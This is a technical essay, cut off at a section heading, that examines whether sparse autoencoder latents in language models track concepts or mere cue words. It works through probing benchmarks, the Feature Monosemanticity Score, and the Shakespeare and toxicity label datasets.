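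These results weaken a common interpretation of classification scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a metric in SAEBench, a collection of tests for autoencoders, that measures the accuracy of a classifier trained on a few latents. High accuracy is supposed to mean that concepts align with small numbers of latents, but it could equally mean that each concept has a few good cue words in the test data.

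### Accidental cues in real datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and passed the last token's activation at layer 20 through public autoencoders. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on the latents whose mean activations differed most between the yes and no examples. The main probes used 16 or 128 latents, and the team compared them with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

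To be realistic, the comparison tested whether adding latent-based probes would help someone who already had the other methods and picked the best one on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes gave no meaningful gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either. Across eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, performance rose slightly over time, but the trend was not statistically significant.

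They also looked for the best single latent on each task. Many fitted the task, such as one for basketball teams and players with an AUC of 0.943. Others appeared to respond to something incidental:

| Task | What the best latent appears to detect | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text by ChatGPT or by a person | periods and other punctuation | 0.82 |
| Headlines from Obama's presidency | strings of numbers | 0.782 |
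| Questions about causes | questions that begin with "Why?" | 0.947 |
| Three separate news topics | the length of the text | 0.988 to 0.991 |

The punctuation latent separates the two sets because the probes read only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. If the latent were a pure on-off detector, an AUC of 0.82 would mean that it fired 64 percentage points more often on one set than on the other. The difference in endings probably comes from how the texts were collected or cleaned, and trimming the final character could remove much of it.

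The same latent was the best one for all three news topics, so it can hardly be detecting a topic. The latent for "Why?" is a less clear case. Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious, but people also ordinarily use "why" to ask about a cause.

A latent can also match its task almost perfectly on one dataset and still depend on particular words. One task asks whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the best latent had an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and didn't respond to the French one. English sentences alone could not have distinguished this latent from one that detects mentions of living rooms in any language.

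Some latents carry over between languages. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a coffee latent in public autoencoders for Llama 3.1-8B that also fired on coffee terms in German and Japanese. So only some latents depend on one language, and a single translated test set can reveal that dependence.

### Do irrelevant latents explain poor transfer?

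Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets whose texts differed from the training data, for example in language or in the spelling of names. Latent-based probes often did worse than logistic regression on the activations in these tests. The latent-based probes may have relied on latents that respond to accidental cues, and the researchers tested this by pruning such latents.

The researchers took three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly and kept the eight latents with the largest mean differences for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank latents lower if they seemed spurious given the change in the data. The researchers then trained probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If irrelevant latents were causing the poor transfer, probes trained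 on fewer latents should have transferred better.

Pruning from eight latents to one raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on logical entailment. It did not help on the third task, classifying whether a historical figure was a politician, which seems to need several latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the data. For "living room", the AUC of even the most relevant latent fell by about 0.35. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations were not the main reason for poor transfer, and that the relevant latents themselves did not generalize.

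This is fair evidence against one version of the problem, in which a probe fails because unrelated latents get mixed in with good ones, but it is weaker evidence about lexical proxies. A latent that fires only on the English phrase "living room" gets a high relevance rank because its description mentions living rooms, so pruning keeps it. The latent still fails to follow the concept when the words change, as they do in French.

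The ranking was also imperfect. The lowest-ranked latent for "living room", described as detecting materials and equipment for scientific experiments, had the highest AUC on the French sentences (0.648). Either its description was poor or the French test set had an accidental cue of its own. Three tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that poor transfer also comes from ordinary autoencoder training, which encourages shortcuts and does little to encourage latents that generalize. Changing the training objective improved results on unfamiliar data, although probes on the raw activations still did better. These results fit the idea that the weakness lies in the latents as well as in how people select them.

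### Ordinary probes find the same flaws

Accidental cues also mislead classifiers that don't use an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression directly on activations to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The classifier responded most strongly to punctuation, just as the latent had. Anyone who trains a classifier on this dataset risks the same mistake, so it isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

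Labels can be wrong too, and a latent may then be better than its score suggests. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent had an AUC of only 0.76 and often fired on sentences labelled "grammatical". Many of these were plainly ungrammatical, including "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers had three language models vote on whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and the majority disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, including the one about tobacco, so finding the errors did not require an autoencoder.

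The comparison also depends on pooling. On a sample of 60 tasks, taking each latent's maximum over the text raised the share of tasks won by latent-based probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the competing probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when Kantamneni and colleagues added competitors that could also use the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage came from access to more of the text.

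Sparse latents do have a practical advantage over an ordinary probe. Public sites already provide example texts and descriptions for them, and a probe built from several latents can reveal several cues separately. An ordinary probe combines all the useful cues into one direction, so a reader who inspects its highest-scoring examples may notice only the most obvious cue.

### When the automatic description is wrong

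People who select a latent from labelled data often check its automatic description, but the description can be wrong and hide the cue the latent responds to. The punctuation latent was described as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", which neither mentions punctuation nor explains the latent's success. A description can also be wrong about a latent that seems to track the intended concept. One latent picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues took its performance as evidence that it really fires on Italian concepts.

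Ronge and colleagues found several latents whose descriptions name a concept although the latent follows a string of letters or a fixed phrase:

| Automatic description | What the latent fired on |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | the token "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | the word "exposure", including in photography |
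| References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |

The last of these did not fire on "coffee" by itself. Another latent, supposedly for discussions of climate change, was active on over 96 per cent of tokens.

The first error probably has the same cause as errors in contrastive selection. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so most passages that activate a latent for "coff" will be about coffee. A language model given a sample of them will reasonably guess that the latent represents coffee. The guess may also score well when a second model tests it, since the test passages come from similar text and rarely include the word "coffin".

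Closely related descriptions can also make latents seem more distinct than they are. Ronge and colleagues found five latents in one layer whose descriptions referred to different aspects of coffee, such as café culture or cultural significance. They wrote ten words or phrases for each description and measured how strongly every latent responded. The matching latent had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. They chose these examples by hand, and other latents they examined fitted their descriptions well, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

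A latent's ranking on labelled data and its automatic description can both wrongly suggest that it detects a concept. Suppose a latent that detects a swear word ranks first on a toxicity dataset, and its automatic description is "hostile or offensive language". The description may come from passages in which swearing and hostility occur together, as they do in the labelled data, in which case it doesn't independently confirm that the latent detects hostility.

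## Removing the best latents one at a time: the experiment with "shall" and profanity

The "shall" latent and the profanity latent both come from an experiment that Härle and colleagues presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to measure monosemanticity, the degree to which one latent stands for one concept, and to increase it by training autoencoders on concept labels. They weren't looking for word detectors, but in an appendix they gave them as a likely reason why accuracy fell so slowly when they removed the best latents for a concept.

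### The texts and the two kinds of autoencoder

The toxicity texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of short passages rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. Härle and colleagues split the passages into two classes at a rating of 0.5. Their second dataset pairs Shakespeare's lines with modern versions, and a third has word-level labels for 24 kinds of private information, such as surnames and telephone numbers.

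*Shakespearizing Modern Language Using Copy-Enriched Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes the Shakespeare data, which pairs 16 plays with line-by-line modern paraphrases from Sparknotes, an educational website. The training set has 18,395 sentences from 14 plays, the validation set has 1,218 sentences from *Twelfth Night*, and the test set is *Romeo and Juliet*. Härle and colleagues evidently ranked the latents on *Twelfth Night*, since their decision trees use 1,218 original and 1,218 modern sentences and their five example sentences all come from that play.

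Paraphrases make a good comparison set because both versions of a line have the same subject matter, so a latent for shipwrecks or love letters would not help tell them apart. But the versions differ in vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and length, and the modern ones also reflect the habits of the Sparknotes writers.

For each dataset, the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder and a label-trained one on activations from Llama3-8B, taken after block 3 for Shakespeare and block 11 for toxicity. The label-trained version reserves one latent, called the conditioned latent, for each concept and adds a loss term that pushes it towards the label, without using labels for the other latents.

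Both versions made 100 passes over the labelled dataset. Half of the Shakespeare dataset is his original text, so archaic words are far more frequent in it than in web text, which should favor latents for them. The dataset is also small. At 14 tokens per sentence, the training plays and their paraphrases would total about half a million tokens, while a public autoencoder used for comparison had trained on 8.5 billion. One standard test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as before. The ordinary Shakespeare autoencoder scored 0.60 and the public one 0.99.

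### Ranking latents with decision trees

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every labelled text through the language model and the autoencoder, and record the latents' values.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from these values. The latent at the root split counts as the best one, and its accuracy alone is the feature capacity.
3. Let the tree ask further questions, and record how accuracy rises as it uses more latents.
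4. Delete the root latent from the data, fit a new tree and record the accuracy of its root latent. Repeat until the accuracy levels off.

The trees gave both classes equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The counts that Härle and colleagues print in their trees show how often the best latent passed its threshold:

| Best latent | Texts with the concept above the threshold | Other texts above the threshold | Accuracy |
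|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, Shakespeare | 67% | 28% | 69% |
| Label-trained autoencoder, Shakespeare | 89% | 11% | 89% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, toxicity | 49% | 10% | 69% |
| Label-trained autoencoder, toxicity | 75% | 19% | 78% |

Before weighting, the toxicity data contained 4,349 toxic texts and 15,463 harmless ones. At its threshold, the ordinary latent flagged 3,682 texts, of which 58 per cent were toxic. The conditioned latent flagged 6,270, of which 52 per cent were toxic, so it caught over a thousand more toxic texts. Someone running a monitor would probably choose a higher threshold than the tree did, to reduce false alarms.

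Labels helped on the other measures too. For all 26 concepts, the root latent in the label-trained autoencoder was the one the researchers had reserved for that concept. The ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to match that single latent, and hundreds for some kinds of private information, such as IP addresses. The researchers also report a rank correlation between latent value and label, which converts to an average AUC of about 0.80 for the conditioned latents and 0.59 for the ordinary ones.

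### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

The Feature Monosemanticity Score combines the feature capacity with two measures of how far the concept is confined to one latent. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy of the best latent and $A_p$ for the accuracy of the best remaining latent after removing the top $p$. The local part is

$$\text{local}_p = 2\,(A_0 - A_p)$$

If the best latent is perfect and all the others are at chance, this equals $2(1-0.5)=1$. If the next latent is just as good, it equals 0.

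The global part measures how much other latents add. Write $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n$ for the tree's accuracy as it grows, up to the point where it classifies almost every text correctly. Then

$$\text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i - A_0)$$

Suppose the best latent scores 0.7 alone and the growing tree scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The average gain over 0.7 is 0.15, so the global part is 0.85. In the short program Härle and colleagues publish with their work, each step makes the tree one level deeper, which can add several latents at once. The program also limits both parts to between 0 and 1.

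The whole score for one concept is

$$\text{FMS@}p = A_0 \times \frac{\text{local}_p + \text{global}}{2}$$

With one latent removed, the ordinary autoencoder scores $0.69 \times (0.00 + 0.74)/2 = 0.26$ on toxicity and 0.28 on Shakespeare. The label-trained autoencoder scores 0.37 on toxicity and $0.89 \times (0.34 + 0.95)/2 = 0.57$ on Shakespeare.

These numbers are harder to interpret than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests. No tree can be more than 100 per cent accurate, so the average gain is at most $1-A_0$ and the global part is at least $A_0$. A latent with a capacity of 0.69 therefore scores at least $0.69^2/2 = 0.24$, even if the next latent is equally good. The ordinary autoencoder's score of 0.26 on toxicity is just above this minimum.

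An autoencoder with no information about a concept would get nearly the same score. Its best latent would perform at chance, removing it would change nothing, and adding others wouldn't help, so the score would be $0.5 \times (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25$. Readers need both the capacity and the score to distinguish these cases.

The scores also depend on how the local and global parts are averaged. With a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, the ordinary autoencoder drops to 0.01 on toxicity and 0.03 on Shakespeare, and the label-trained one drops to 0.19 and 0.44. Härle and colleagues preferred the arithmetic mean partly because the harmonic mean reacts strongly to small fluctuations near zero. The label-trained autoencoder scores higher with either mean.

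### The exclusion curve and the shuffled labels

An exclusion curve plots $A_p$ against the number of latents removed. For a perfectly isolated concept, it would start near 100 per cent and fall to 50 as soon as the first latent was gone. Since the local part is twice the drop in accuracy, the published scores give three points on each curve, to within about one percentage point:

| Autoencoder and concept | Best latent | Best after removing one | Best after removing five |
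|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, toxicity | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Label-trained, toxicity | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Public, toxicity | 79% | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary, Shakespeare | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| Label-trained, Shakespeare | 89% | 72% | 67% |
| Public, Shakespeare | 81% | 79% | 73% |

The label-trained autoencoders have steeper curves because their first latent is better. Once that latent is removed, the remaining ones do about as well as those in the ordinary autoencoder, or slightly better. Training on labels added a good detector without taking information about the concept away from the other latents.

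The public autoencoder was trained without labels, yet its best toxicity latent is as accurate as the label-trained autoencoder's and stands out more from the other latents. The public autoencoder scores 0.42 on toxicity, and the label-trained one scores 0.37. Some of the ordinary autoencoder's weakness on these concepts therefore probably comes from its small training set rather than the lack of labels. The public autoencoder did much worse than the label-trained one on private information, scoring 0.24 against 0.62.

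As a baseline, Härle and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly shuffled labels. Shuffling destroys any real relation between the latents and the labels, so the resulting accuracy of about 50 per cent is due to chance. With the real labels, accuracy is still well above this baseline after five removals and approaches it only slowly.

The researchers attribute this slow approach "most likely" to "(spurious)" correlations in the latents. Their examples are words associated with the concept, such as "shall" for Shakespeare and derogatory terms for toxicity. On this account, removing a latent leaves every cue word in the texts, and other latents still respond to those words.

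That may well be right, but the shuffled baseline can't confirm it. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the cue words as thoroughly as their link to the concept, so a latent for Shakespeare's style and a latent for "thou" would both fall to chance. The gap between the real and shuffled curves therefore shows that many latents carry information about the label, but not what kind of information.

### The example latents

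Härle and colleagues illustrate the explanation by shading the tokens on which particular latents fire. The profanity latent ranks second for toxicity, and the "shall" latent ranks third for Shakespeare. In both cases, the conditioned latent ranks first and fires across the sentence. The two word latents therefore appear to be unlabelled latents in the label-trained autoencoders, not the best latents of an ordinary autoencoder.

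Each latent appears with only five texts. Every Shakespeare sentence contains "shall", and every toxicity text contains a form of the same swear word, so the examples can't show whether the word latents stay inactive on a Shakespearean line without "shall" or a threat without swearing. The examples also don't include texts that contain the word but not the concept, such as a modern sentence with "shall". The same gaps apply to the conditioned latents, which might also depend on these words.

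A latent that fires across a whole sentence is weaker evidence that it represents style than it seems. The Shakespeare and toxicity datasets label whole texts, so training gave every token the label of its text. The conditioned latent therefore learned to activate strongly on every token of a Shakespearean sentence, including tokens that could occur in any century. It could also keep firing after "shall" because attention carries information about that word to later tokens.

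Tokens before the cue word are more informative, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. One of the sentences is "By the Lord, madam, you wrong me, and the world shall know it." If the conditioned latent fires on "you wrong me", it can't be responding to "shall". It could still be responding to "By the Lord, madam", which contains cues of its own.

One toxicity example begins "Zero is the number of", followed by the swear word. Those first five words aren't toxic. If the conditioned latent fires on them, it is either reproducing its training labels or has learned that such openings often lead to swearing. Someone who wants to know which part of a text is toxic might find the profanity latent more useful.

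### How much of the curve single words can explain

The formula for the accuracy of a perfect word detector, $(1+p_1-p_0)/2$, makes it possible to check the explanation against the published results.

The "shall" latent ranks third, so its accuracy should lie between those of the second and sixth latents, roughly 67 to 72 per cent. A latent that detected only "shall" would score 67 per cent only if the word occurred in at least 34 per cent of the original sentences, and in more if it also occurred in the paraphrases. "Shall" is far less common than that in Shakespeare, so the latent must respond to much more than "shall", which fits the researchers' phrase "words like". It could detect a group of archaic words, or respond weakly to something else that separates the two sets. The same calculation holds if the latent belongs to the ordinary autoencoder, where the third-best latent scored about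 68 per cent.

The best Shakespeare latent in the ordinary autoencoder is even less like a detector for a single archaic word. It passed its threshold on 67 per cent of the original sentences and 28 per cent of the modern ones. It may respond to punctuation or to several very common words. In the public autoencoder, at least six latents scored about 73 per cent or more. To score 73 per cent by detecting a single word, a latent would need one that appears in 46 percentage points more of the original sentences than the modern ones, and it is hard to think of one such word, let alone six.

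The sparsity setting supports the same conclusion. With one latent in 12 kept at each token, the average latent is active on one token in 12. If its activity were independent from token to token, it would be active at least once in 65 per cent of 12-token sentences. A latent that fired only on "shall" would be active much less often than average. Some latents may well fire that rarely, but they can't have supplied most of the accuracy on Shakespeare.

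Toxicity fits the explanation better. The best latent in the ordinary autoencoder passed its threshold on 49 per cent of toxic texts and 10 per cent of harmless ones, which is plausible for a detector of swearing in general. The second-best latent in the label-trained autoencoder reached about 71 per cent accuracy, which requires a gap of 42 points between its rates on toxic and harmless texts. Detecting one swear word would probably not produce that gap, but detecting derogatory terms as a group could. Accuracy in the ordinary autoencoder dropped from 69 to 62 per cent over the next few removals, as it would if a handful of latents covered most of the swearing.

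The slow fall could also have other causes. The autoencoder might have several near-copies of one concept latent, or split the concept by context. The researchers could have narrowed down the causes by measuring how much of each latent's accuracy comes from texts that contain the cue words, but they offer their explanation without this measurement.

### Spurious cues or parts of the concept

In the paper's main text, Härle and colleagues interpret the same kind of latent more favorably. For toxicity, the local part nearly doubles, from 0.14 with one latent removed to 0.27 with five. They take this to mean that the additional latents detect "meaningful sub-components of the concept", and suggest dividing toxicity into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity. They illustrate this with the appendix examples, which include the latent that fires only on derogatory terms.

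Another appendix cites those same examples as spurious correlations. Both descriptions can be true of profanity, depending on whether swearing counts as part of toxicity. The increase from 0.14 to 0.27 doesn't favor either one. It corresponds to accuracy falling from about 71 to 65 per cent as the next four latents are removed, which would happen whether those latents detected threats, insults and slurs or four different swear words.

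The Shakespeare results show a similar pattern, with the local part rising from 0.34 to 0.45, but there the paper doesn't describe the extra latents as components of the style. Reading the most active tokens of the top ten latents for each concept would have been a simple way to check which description fits.

### What the score can and cannot detect

The score does detect whether several latents carry the same information, which matters to anyone who wants to read or adjust one concept through one latent. Härle and colleagues give the username "20jey.malov" as an example. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latents for usernames and email addresses either both fired or neither did, and the score for usernames was 0.26. In the label-trained one, only the username latent fired strongly, and the score was 0.68.

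But the score has no term for whether the latent follows the concept or a word. The next table gives four invented cases, assuming that a larger tree does no better than the best latent alone:

| What the autoencoder contains | Best latent | After removing it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector for one word, found in 90% of concept texts and 1% of others, and no other cue | 94.5% | 50% | 0.89 |
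| One concept latent, and a word detector that is 75% accurate | 95% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Two equally good concept latents | 95% | 95% | 0.48 |
| Nothing related to the concept | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The lexical proxy gets the highest score. Real latents could come close, such as the one Kantamneni and colleagues found for the English phrase "living room". If no other latent in the autoencoder detected that phrase, this one would score as well as an excellent concept latent.

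The second case shows the opposite error, in which a latent that follows the concept well scores low because the dataset contains a good cue word and another latent detects it. This may be why even the conditioned Shakespeare latent has a local part of only 0.34. Its accuracy is 89 per cent, so its local part could have reached 0.78 if all the other latents had been at chance.

Replacing the decision tree wouldn't fix this. The researchers outline a version of the score that uses linear classifiers called support vector machines, but these would learn from the same labels and reward the same words. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no concept labels, so a latent wouldn't score well just because its word happens to go with a label. A word detector might still score highly, since the texts that activate it have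 something obvious in common.

A "shall" latent may also deserve a high score for monosemanticity, because it may detect exactly one thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a conceptual paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a monosemantic unit must match a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and that splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A latent for one word could meet both conditions and so be monosemantic, even though the label "Shakespearean style" would be wrong.

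## When a typical word is part of the concept: style and toxicity compared

Word choice is part of Shakespeare's style, but a latent that fires on "shall" will wrongly mark leases as Shakespearean. Swearing raises a similar problem for toxicity, because people swear when they are delighted as well as when they are hostile. A latent for such a word could be a lexical proxy, or it could detect one real part of the concept. Which description fits depends partly on what the labels mean, and they mean quite different things in the two datasets.

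### What the Shakespeare labels separate

Xu, Ritter and colleagues (2012), in *Paraphrasing for Style*, built the paired dataset that Härle and colleagues later used. They collected modern translations of 17 plays from the study site Sparknotes, and an alignment program matched 21,079 of the 31,718 sentence pairs. They also collected translations of eight plays from Enotes, another study site, whose wording is much closer to the originals. In some held-out lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, 56.5 per cent of the words in the Sparknotes version also appear in the matching original line, compared with 75.9 per cent in the Enotes version, according to the dataset's code repository, *cocoxu/Shakespeare*. The autoencoders were given the Sparknotes version, in which the originals and translations are easier to tell apart, though they still share over half their words.

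The training plays contain about 12,390 distinct words in the originals and 10,050 in the paraphrases, according to *Shakespearizing Modern Language Using Copy-Enriched Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. About 6,330 words occur in both, so roughly 6,000 occur only in the originals. Most of these are probably too rare to get their own latent.

An earlier paper on label-trained autoencoders, *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024), gave each original line the label 1 and each modern line the label 0. These labels reliably record where a line came from, which isn't the same as its style. The originals are 400 years older than the paraphrases and come from stage plays, while the paraphrases are simplified explanations for high-school students. A latent could separate the two sets by responding to any of these differences. In *SCAR*, the ordinary autoencoder's best Shakespeare latent was more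 active on the modern lines, so it may have detected some pattern common in the paraphrases.

The labels also can't separate Shakespeare from other writers of his time. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of style, uses the same pairs but describes the labels as historical and contemporary English. It also includes the King James Bible of 1611, which is full of "hath" and "thou". A latent for the English of that period would fire on the Bible and still score well on the Shakespeare data. "Hath" is a fair part of the concept if the concept is archaic English, but it is of little use for identifying Shakespeare's own style, because other writers of his time used it too.

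### How often the typical words occur

The dataset's published statistics don't cover individual words, but counts from elsewhere give a reasonable idea of their frequency. Open Source Shakespeare's *Shakespeare text statistics* gives a total of 884,421 words for Shakespeare's 43 works. The same site's *Shakespeare concordance* lists 5,782 uses of "thou", 2,035 of "hath" and only 394 of "has". Folger Digital Texts' *Concordance of Macbeth* gives 68 uses of "shall" in a play of roughly 17,000 words. A teaching page from Lancaster University gives 200 uses of "shall" or "shan't" in FLOB, a collection of about a million words of British English from the early 1990s.

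The original sentences average 11.8 words. The last column below estimates how many 12-word sentences would contain the word if it occurred at random:

| Word and source | Uses per 1,000 words | Share of 12-word sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "thou", all of Shakespeare | 6.5 | 7.6% |
| "shall", *Macbeth* | 4.0 | 4.7% |
| "hath", all of Shakespeare | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| "has", all of Shakespeare | 0.4 | 0.5% |
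| "shall" or "shan't", modern British English | 0.2 | 0.2% |

"Shall" is about 20 times as common in *Macbeth* as in the modern collection, but it would still be missing from 19 out of 20 original sentences. A perfect detector for "shall" would have a balanced accuracy of about 52 per cent, and one for "thou" about 54 per cent.

Detecting several typical words together still wouldn't account for the roughly 70 per cent accuracy of the "shall" latent that Härle and colleagues found. *Macbeth* has 93 uses of "thou", 61 of "thee", 52 of "thy" and 52 of "hath". With "shall", these words make up about 1.9 per cent of the play, so about a fifth of 12-word sentences would contain at least one of them. The true share is probably lower, because "thou" and "thy" tend to occur together. A latent that detected all five words perfectly would reach about 60 per cent accuracy.

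A word that seems typical of a style can be less common than its alternative. Shakespeare wrote "you" 13,989 times, more than twice as often as "thou", so a latent that detects "thou" would miss many of the lines in which one character addresses another.

### Style in words and in phrases

Word choice can identify a writer. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of function words, such as "upon", to attribute the disputed *Federalist* papers to James Madison. But such studies compare rates over long stretches of text, since a single "upon" or "shall" is weak evidence of authorship. A latent's maximum over one line shows whether the word occurred there but not its rate, which is what helps identify the writer.

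Xu and colleagues tested how well word statistics match human judgments of style. They had several programs turn modern lines from *Romeo and Juliet* into Shakespearean English, and two of the researchers rated the results. Scores from a classifier that used only words and short word sequences correlated at 0.47 with each researcher's ratings. The two researchers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64, so the classifier captured a good part of what they agreed on. However, it used word sequences as well as single words, and all the rated lines were machine-written.

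Replacing words one at a time works less well. Xu and colleagues built one program from a dictionary of 68,709 words and phrases with modern equivalents, and another from the paired lines. Both changed the modern text by about the same amount, but the raters scored the one trained on paired lines higher for style. The dictionary program's output also overlapped less with Shakespeare's text than the unchanged modern lines did.

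One reason is that a phrase can sound archaic even when none of its words do. The best program rewrote a line from *Star Wars*, "Father, please! Help me!", as "father, i pray you, help me!", in which every word is still in use. *Did Shakespeare Consciously Use Archaic English?* argues that archaic words rarely appear in the plays outside particular phrases, and therefore proposes identifying them by their contexts and grammar instead of looking them up in a dictionary.

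Many of Shakespeare's lines contain no archaic word. *Shakespearizing Modern Language* prints eight original lines from *Romeo and Juliet* as examples. Only three have a plainly archaic word ("fie", "thy" and "hence"), and none has "shall", "thou" or "hath". "One kiss, and I'll descend" differs from its paraphrase, "Give me one kiss and I'll go down", mainly in its compressed grammar and in the verb "descend", which is also modern English.

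The word "shall" is a small part of Shakespearean style, and it counts toward the style only alongside other features. A concept latent could reasonably fire more strongly when a Shakespearean line contains the word.

### Where the toxicity labels come from

The toxicity labels come from another classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and scored them with the Perspective API, a commercial tool for finding toxic comments. Perspective's developers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. They trained a neural network on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and adjusted its scores so they can be read as probabilities.

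Toxic text is rare online, so Gehman and colleagues sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. The first halves, called prompts, average 11.7 tokens, and 21,744 of them count as toxic at the 0.5 threshold. Härle and colleagues used almost exactly a fifth as many toxic texts in their trees as there are toxic prompts, and the same fraction for harmless texts, so they evidently classified half-sentences. Half a sentence rarely has enough context to reveal sarcasm or a veiled threat, which makes a swear word unusually informative.

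To check Perspective's labels, three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and found 88 per cent agreement. Agreement was 80 per cent on text generated by GPT-2. The labels therefore seem useful but far from exact, and 100 documents are too few to reveal errors that affect particular groups of speakers.

Gehman and colleagues cite studies from 2018 to 2020 in which toxicity detectors made such errors, overestimating the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. They attribute this partly to the detectors' reliance on swear words, slurs and other "bad" words. A latent trained or selected on Perspective's scores can reproduce these errors. If Perspective labels a friendly message toxic because it contains a swear word, the message raises the measured accuracy of a profanity latent and lowers that of a latent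 that correctly stays inactive.

Testing a latent on a second dataset doesn't expose a shared bias in the labels if both datasets have the same kind of labels. In *SCAR*, the conditioned toxicity latent also tracked toxicity in ToxicChat, a collection of conversations it wasn't trained on. This shows that the latent works on a different kind of text. But *SCAR* again took its graded toxicity scores from Perspective, so the test couldn't reveal a bias towards swear words that both sets of labels share.

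However, Perspective detects more than swear words. Gehman and colleagues prevented GPT-2 from writing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs, then generated 25 continuations for each prompt. The chance that Perspective would flag at least one continuation as toxic fell only from 48 to 43 per cent with harmless prompts, and from 88 to 81 per cent with toxic ones. Some of the flagged text may contain milder insults that a list of obscenities would omit. One prompt in *SCAR* calls the American government stupid without swearing, and its toxicity score is 0.65.

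### Friendly swearing and polite contempt

A latent that detects profanity perfectly makes two kinds of error when used to detect toxicity. It raises a false alarm when someone congratulates a teammate on a goal and adds a swear word for emphasis. It also misses mockery that contains no swear words, such as "How brave of you to wear that." *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting implicit hate speech, gives the example of "brave", which looks like praise but can mock someone's body or clothes in the right context.

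How often the detector raises false alarms or misses hostile messages depends on how people in a particular place talk. The share of its alarms that are correct equals the share of messages with swearing that are hostile, so if one in 50 such messages in a group chat is hostile, 49 of 50 alarms will be false. The detector catches only hostile messages that contain swearing, so it will catch none on a forum that already deletes swearing automatically.

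Researchers have tested toxicity classifiers for both errors. HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test sentences, includes harmless uses of profanity as well as hateful statements without it. ToxiGen, from 2022, consists of machine-generated statements about demographic groups, many of them written to get past a classifier. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the ToxiGen results as showing that standard classifiers did worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate. It also cites evidence that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often misread hateful metaphors, so the difficulty isn't limited to word lists.

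*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same weakness in Bangla, where classifiers often misjudged dehumanizing sentences that had no overt profanity. Its examples of implicit hate include a sentence that translates as "Nowadays everyone is a leader". None of those words is hostile, and a reader needs to know whom the writer is mocking. Even a latent that followed the concept well could not be expected to get that sentence right every time from its text alone.

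Implicit hate also takes many forms. *SMARTER* (2025), a method for detecting toxicity and explaining the decision, uses a dataset of 19,112 Twitter posts labelled as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. Of the implicit posts, 4,153 have finer labels: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. An ironic joke and a threat have little wording in common, so one latent may not cover all these categories.

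The results of *HatePrototypes* (2025) suggest that language models represent something common to explicit and implicit hate. The paper classifies texts by comparing a model's internal representation of each one with prototypes, which are typical representations of the classes. In two families of models, prototypes built from explicit hate also worked on implicit hate, and vice versa. The experiments didn't involve sparse autoencoders, so they don't show that any single latent captures what the two kinds of hate have in common. The implicit posts in the Twitter dataset would be a good test of a toxicity latent, once someone had removed any that contain slurs or swearing.

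### Choosing toxicity latents with a string of swear words

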